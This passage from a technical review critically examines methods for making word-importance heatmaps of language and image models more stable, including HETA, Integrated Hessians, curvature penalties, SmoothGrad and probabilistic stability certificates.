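| Masking only | 0.022 | 0.70 |
| Hessian and masking, no attention share | 0.049 | 0.68 |
| Hessian and masking, equal attention shares | 0.038 | 0.61 |

The explanation that used only the Hessian was the least stable on both tests. The paper says that dropping the Hessian notably increases sensitivity to noise, but its figures don't support this. In a separate comparison of weights, setting the Hessian's weight to zero lowered the variation from 0.025 to 0.022. The noise test also compares raw scores, which favours versions with smaller scores.

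The rewriting test is more favourable. In the same comparison, moving from no weight on the Hessian to equal weights raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.91. A mixture can be more stable than any of its parts if their errors partly cancel. The last two rows of the table give a rough idea of the noise in these figures. Their correlations should be identical, because giving every token an equal attention share multiplies all the scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, but they differ by 0.07. The gain from 0.70 to 0.91 is three times as large and is probably real, at least for this model and dataset.

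Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA did better on both tests than the methods they compared it with. As they describe the tests, neither requires the model to predict the same next token after the change, so some of the instability could come from changes in the output.

Other experiments suggest that the Hessian makes explanations somewhat more faithful. One test, averaged over four decoders, swapped internal signals between texts and checked whether any of a method's top five tokens lay in the passage containing the evidence. At least one did in 86% of cases with full HETA and 77% without the Hessian. Removing the masking component instead lowered the figure to 73%, and removing the attention share lowered it to 70%. The Hessian was the least important of the three components on all six measures in that comparison.

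### Scores above the maximum

HETA's most striking results come from a test in which a passage with the answer to a science question follows an irrelevant passage from a story. The alignment score is the share of importance on the relevant words in the science passage, minus the share on the story. Because the shares add up to 1, this difference cannot exceed 1, but the published scores reach 5.10 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the best competing method gets 3.78.

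The paper gives no scale for these numbers. An earlier draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same definition and the same score of 5.10. The scores might be percentages, but then the relevant words would get only 5.1 percentage points more of the total importance than an irrelevant story, which would be a much less impressive result. Without a scale, the scores can at most be used to rank the methods.

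The reported speed is also hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Pramanik and colleagues report that full HETA takes 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder, on one A100 graphics card. The algorithm masks every token in turn and reruns the model each time. One run takes about 6 trillion operations, so masking alone requires roughly 3,000 trillion per text. At the card's peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second, that takes about 10 seconds per text, or 10,000 seconds in all. Reusing the calculations for tokens before the masked one would save only about half. The timing presumably comes from a faster procedure than the published one.

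### The cost of computing and reading pairs

A text of $n$ words has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of words. "This movie was not bad" has 10, a 20-word sentence has 190, and a 230-word film review has 26,335.

Integrated Hessians avoids the exponential running time of exact Shapley interactions. On a small network with 500 input features, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a random-sampling version of one Shapley method would need about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs. Integrated Hessians usually needs fewer than 300 points along the path, and often about 50. Long texts still require a lot of computation, because each point needs one Hessian-vector product per word. Singla and colleagues note that each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. A 100-word text with 50 points therefore needs 5,000 Hessian-vector products, while ordinary integrated gradients would need 50 gradients.

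Calculating the second difference for every pair in the same text would take 5,051 model runs: one for the full text, 100 with one word missing and 4,950 with two missing. Second differences are exact for deletions, but they can miss redundancy among more than two words. In the review with "superb", "wonderful" and "great", deleting any two leaves the confidence at 0.95, so every second difference is zero. Integrated Hessians still gives each pair −0.0625, because its path passes through points where all three words are only partly present.

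Software can show only the strongest pairs. That is reasonable if strong interactions are as sparse as some studies of language models suggest, though an edit can change a list of top pairs just as it can change a list of top words. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this kind of display with eight Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. They rank each pair by the stronger of its two directed scores, and compare this with a ranking that adds the two words' ordinary scores and then takes the absolute value. Words scoring 0.3 and −0.3 total zero in the second ranking, so it is bound to miss them. They chose that ranking to show what single-word scores miss, but taking absolute values before adding would give the pair 0.6 and make the contrast smaller.

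Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing pairs. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) cites extensive user studies by other researchers, who concluded that pairwise displays were necessary for understanding complex models that combine several kinds of input. In a model that matches captions with images, it is natural to show pairs such as a word and a region of the picture. But 20 words form 190 pairs, and a reader who wants to know why a program flagged a job application may find 190 pair scores less useful than 20 word scores.

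A reader who doubts one particular word can delete it and recalculate the leave-one-out heatmap without computing the whole table. This takes 100 model runs for a 100-word text and shows directly whether the other highlights depend on that word.

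## Attempts to make explanations more stable

If overconfidence makes heatmaps shift, training a model to be less confident should stabilize them, and if curvature is the cause, reducing the model's curvature should do so. Reducing curvature does stabilize the heatmaps of small image networks. Feng and colleagues made text models less confident on fragments of text, but they did not measure whether the heatmaps then shifted less.

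### Training models to be unsure about fragments

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their three models to maximise

$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x},y)} \log f_y(\mathbf{x}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and each $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is a fragment left by running input reduction on the training texts. $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. With three labels, entropy is 1.10 when the probabilities are equal and 0.11 when they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The first sum keeps the model accurate on real texts, and the second makes it unsure about fragments. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

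Accuracy on full texts rose from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and hardly changed on the other two tasks. The fragments left by input reduction grew from an average of 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The question about Astor's money now shrinks to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and DrQA's confidence in its answer is 0.52 instead of 0.91.

The table shows how people did with the new fragments, with the change in points since before fine-tuning in brackets.

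| Task | Human score | Preferred to random |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 51.61 (+19.89) | 62.75% (+9.05) |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37% (+4.71) | 50.62% (+8.31) |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.50% (−2.16) | 58.94% (+8.30) |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90% (+3.30) | 56.92% (+7.05) |
| VQA | 51.85% (+11.25) | 61.88% (+0.28) |

Longer fragments would help people even if the model had chosen the words badly. The preference test is fairer because the random fragments have the same length. In that test, the SQuAD fragments improved but the VQA fragments did not, so the higher VQA score may be due only to the extra half word. On entailment, people still did no better than guessing.

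As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on texts cut at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the fragments. Training on short, broken text is therefore not enough, and it has to include the particular fragments on which the model is too confident. Feng and colleagues also rule out the usual correction for overconfidence, which divides all of a model's label scores by one number. That number is chosen to suit the average text, so it does not fix the confidence on particular fragments, and dividing by it never changes which label the model predicts.

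All this evidence is about overconfidence. I doubt that the fine-tuning reduces second-order sensitivity much. For a ten-word question, the leave-one-out heatmap and its change after one deletion depend on the model's confidence for versions with eight, nine and ten words, but the fine-tuning changes its confidence for versions with one or two.

Fine-tuning a model to be unsure about fragments could make heatmaps less stable. If a model's confidence stays at 0.90 whichever words are deleted, every word always scores zero. Once the model has learned to be unsure about fragments, its confidence has to fall at some point as words are deleted, and the scores can change wherever it falls. Redrawing the series of heatmaps for the QuickBooks question after fine-tuning would have shown whether they became more or less stable.

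### Why limiting curvature limits the shift

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* measures the size of the Hessian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this norm never exceeds $H^*$ along a path of length $L$ from the old input to the new one, then

$$\lVert \nabla f(\mathbf{x}) - \nabla f(\mathbf{x}')\rVert \le H^* L$$

The Hessian of the function $0.5y + 0.2z + a(z-y)$ has four nonzero entries, each of size 1, so its norm is 2. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.3 can therefore change the gradient by at most 0.6, and the actual change is 0.42. A norm below 0.7 would have guaranteed that $y$ still ranked above $z$ after this change. The guarantee is weaker for text because replacing a word moves its embedding a long way, and the bound on the gradient change grows with that distance.

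One way to lower the norm is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\sigma_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right)$$

The slope of softplus is $s = 1/(1+e^{-\beta u})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is $\beta s(1-s)$, which reaches its maximum of $\beta/4$ when $s = 1/2$. This maximum is 2.5 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.25 for $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the maximum goes to infinity.

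Limiting each unit's curvature does not by itself limit the network's curvature, because large weights can restore it. Rescaling the weights and biases can change a network's $\beta$ without changing its outputs. Training did not undo the smoothing this way. Without weight decay, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5 cut the average Hessian norm from 504 to 39, while the average size of the weights stayed at about 29.

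### Smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues did not change the trained network and used softplus units only to compute the heatmap. They tested this against an attack that changes a photograph imperceptibly until its heatmap matches a chosen target. For example, the attack gave a dog picture the heatmap of a cat picture, while the network's outputs stayed almost the same. Computing the heatmap with a $\beta$ of about 1 restored the original explanation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed heatmap directly, but this worked much less well than attacking the ordinary one.

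SmoothGrad has a similar effect. It adds random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ to the input $N$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i)$$

Replacing a single ReLU with softplus is equivalent to applying SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its average over noisy copies of the input is the probability that a noisy copy is positive. Under that distribution, this probability equals the softplus slope $1/(1+e^{-\beta u})$. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the equivalence only for this one-layer case, but report that the two methods give similar-looking heatmaps in deeper networks. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

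SmoothGrad and the softplus copy both produce heatmaps for a different function from the one that made the prediction. SmoothGrad's average gradient over noisy copies of the input is the gradient of the model's average output over those copies, so it explains a smoothed version of the model. In the softplus copy, a unit with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69 at an input of zero, where a ReLU outputs 0, and such differences can build up from layer to layer. The experiments compared heatmaps with each other, which cannot establish that the smoothed ones are faithful to the original network.

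Blurring sometimes improves an explanation. In the function $x + y + 0.01\sin(300x)$, a noticeable change in $x$ changes the output by about the same amount, but the slope along $x$ is often far from 1. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings it to within 0.04 of 1 everywhere.

But blurring does not stabilise the explanation of $0.5y + 0.2z + a(z-y)$. The gradient of $y$ is $0.5 - a$, and its average over noise centred on zero is the same, so raising $a$ still swaps the top feature. SmoothGrad removes small-scale fluctuations in the gradient but not broad interactions. Such fluctuations are an unlikely cause of the shift in the QuickBooks heatmaps, which came from deleting whole words. They probably contribute to the instability of gradient scores, since Yang and colleagues found that smoothed gradients were more stable than plain ones when they replaced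 words in film reviews.

### Retraining the network

Retraining the network avoids the mismatch because the heatmap then describes the model that people use. However, retraining cannot help explain decisions the old model made.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* reports on well over a hundred versions of a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. The networks combine softplus units, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) and a direct penalty on the Hessian's norm. Computing the whole Hessian would take too long, so the penalty uses the squared length of the Hessian multiplied by a random vector. On average, this equals the squared norm. A single random vector gives an error of about 6%.

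The table shows the Pearson correlation between gradient heatmaps before and after random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Units | Weight decay | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | none | 81.41% | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | none | 88.84% | 0.49 |
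| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 0.0005 | none | 85.36% | 0.67 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 82.72% | 0.90 |

The first gains in correlation reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more. Adding the mildest penalty shown to the softplus network with $\beta = 10$ raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Going from 0.73 to 0.88 lowered accuracy by another 1.7 points, and going from 0.88 to 0.90 lowered it by 3.8 more. Other explanation methods also improved. With the same mild penalty, the correlation for integrated gradients was 0.82, compared with 0.53 for the unprotected ReLU network.

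The penalty experiments are the best evidence that curvature causes heatmaps to shift, because the penalty changes little else. The mild penalty cut the average Hessian norm from 92 to 18, while the average size of the weights fell only from 11.2 to 10.9. The paper is about defending against manipulation, but its experiments used random noise. An edit found by search would presumably lower the correlations further.

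A strong enough penalty would make the network linear, so its gradient would be the same for every input. The resulting constant heatmap would be correct for that network, so the usual objection to constant explanations does not quite apply. However, a linear network can't represent how "not" changes the effect of "bad" in "not bad".

These methods may also help less in language models, because BERT and Llama already use smooth units. Attention multiplies signals together, which creates curvature that a cap on the units does not remove. The proof that links the Hessian to the weights also covers only fully connected networks.

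In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) obtain more stable explanations from the dynamics of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with almost no extra computation. They link the effect to the model's curvature with respect to its weights and its inputs. But they prove that the gains often do not carry over to explanations based on attention weights when the model uses softmax attention, as standard transformers do. Replacing softmax with kernel-based attention restored the gains, but this requires building a different model.

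### Certificates for a chosen set of words

A certificate is a guarantee, here a statistical one, about how an explanation behaves under many changes at once. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a property they call soft stability. They turn a heatmap into a set by keeping the top quarter of the words, mask the rest and record the model's prediction. Then they add back up to $r$ of the masked words at random. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

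$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha'}\big[\text{same prediction from } \alpha' \text{ as from } \alpha\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chosen set and $\alpha'$ is drawn uniformly from all sets that contain $\alpha$ and at most $r$ more words. An older property, hard stability, requires the prediction to stay the same after every such addition.

In a 40-word text with 10 words in the explanation, there are 31,931 ways to add up to four of the other 30. Instead of trying them all, the algorithm draws $N$ of them at random, runs the model on each and reports the share that kept the prediction. By a standard inequality, this estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

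$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Jin and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.1, which gives $\ln 20 / 0.02 = 149.8$, or 150 runs. If the prediction stays the same in 141 of the 150 runs, the estimate is 0.94, and one can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 0.84. The number of runs does not depend on the length of the text, but limiting the error to 0.01 would take about 15,000 runs.

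The guarantee covers the prediction but not the heatmap. In the review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive label, the set containing only "superb" has a stability rate of 1, because adding other words never changes the label. Yet deleting "superb" moves all the importance to "wonderful".

Conversely, an explanation can have a stability rate below 1 even when the gradient heatmap never changes, as in a linear model. Suppose such a model adds up contributions of 1, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.6 from four words and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. If the explanation is the top word alone, adding both negative words turns the prediction negative, so the stability rate for up to two additions is 6/7.

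The language tests used RoBERTa on 10,653 short texts from six sets of TweetEval, a collection of tweet classification tasks. LIME and SHAP had clearly higher stability rates than gradient methods with image models, but the methods were hard to tell apart with RoBERTa, so the certificate does little to help choose among them for text. Jin and colleagues also caution that the rate depends on the masking method and the number of words kept, and that it is not a guarantee against an adversary, who could still look for the 6% of additions that a rate of 0.94 leaves out.

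Their analysis of smoothing may matter more for shifting heatmaps than the certificate does. They average the model's output over copies of the text in which each word is kept with probability $\lambda$. They prove that this multiplies the joint effect of any $k$ words by $\lambda^k$, where the joint effect is what the words contribute together beyond the effects of smaller groups among them. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effect of a single word falls to half and the interaction of a pair to a quarter.

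For the review with "superb" and "wonderful", the numbers work out as follows.

| | Original model | Smoothed model, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with both words | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 0.11 |
| Score of "wonderful" once "superb" is gone | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The smoothed model no longer gives a blank heatmap for the full review, and the later jump is much smaller. Unlike averaging gradients over noise, smoothing the model acts on the interactions, but it doesn't shrink every second difference. If the review also contains "great" and any one of the three words is enough, the second differences in the full review go from zero to −0.06.

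Jin and colleagues tested how smoothing affects stability rates rather than heatmaps. On 200 longer tweets, with randomly chosen words as the explanation, mild smoothing raised RoBERTa's stability rate more than that of a vision transformer. Stronger smoothing reduced the accuracy of both models, but only gradually, probably because their training involves random masking. Measuring flip rates on the smoothed RoBERTa would be an easy and useful follow-up.

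### Recent training methods

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) stabilises gradients for a different purpose, to stop models relying on misleading cues. An older method, "right for the right reasons", penalises the gradient on features that annotators have marked as irrelevant. But a gradient that is small at the training text can be large at a slightly different one, so Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest gradient they can find on those features near the text. As printed, the versions they use in practice instead use the largest change in the gradient, which is second-order sensitivity.

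They tested this on film reviews with a planted cue.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Penalty on the gradient at the text | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| The same, with SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 68.6% |
| Penalty near the text, random sampling | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Penalty near the text, adversarial search | 86.8% | 83.0% |

The worst-group figures vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for the last row. But average accuracy rises substantially when the penalty covers the neighbourhood of the text, and SmoothGrad produces only a small part of that gain. This suggests that unstable gradients were hiding the model's reliance on the cue.

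The evidence is indirect because the text results measure accuracy, not gradient stability. The main comparison of gradient stability covers four image datasets. On handwritten digits with a planted cue, the searched version lowered a bound on variation in the gradients of irrelevant pixels from about 500 to 2. On skin images, the bound fell only from 6,700 to 3,500. Even a perfect result would still allow the relevant words to swap places in the importance ranking.

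*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models to explain their own answers more faithfully. Each explanation is a single word, and the training target is the word that a deletion-based score ranks highest. If a harmless edit changes that top-ranked word from "slow" to "painfully", a model that had learned the task perfectly would change its explanation too. Such training can make self-explanations more faithful, but there is no reason to expect them to be more stable than the scores used to train them.

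Of these recent training studies, only *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) clearly measures both stability and faithfulness, but it concerns image heatmaps. It starts from adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when someone alters the input slightly. The resulting heatmaps were sparser and changed less under random noise, but they could become less stable relative to the change in the model's output. Adding a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps improved both kinds of stability without making the explanations less faithful.

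The side effect of adversarial training fits the distinction between first-order and second-order sensitivity. If training halves the change in the output but reduces the change in the heatmap by only a tenth, the heatmap is steadier in absolute terms, but it changes almost twice as much as before for a given change in the output. Adversarial training can therefore make predictions more robust while widening the gap that Feng and colleagues described.
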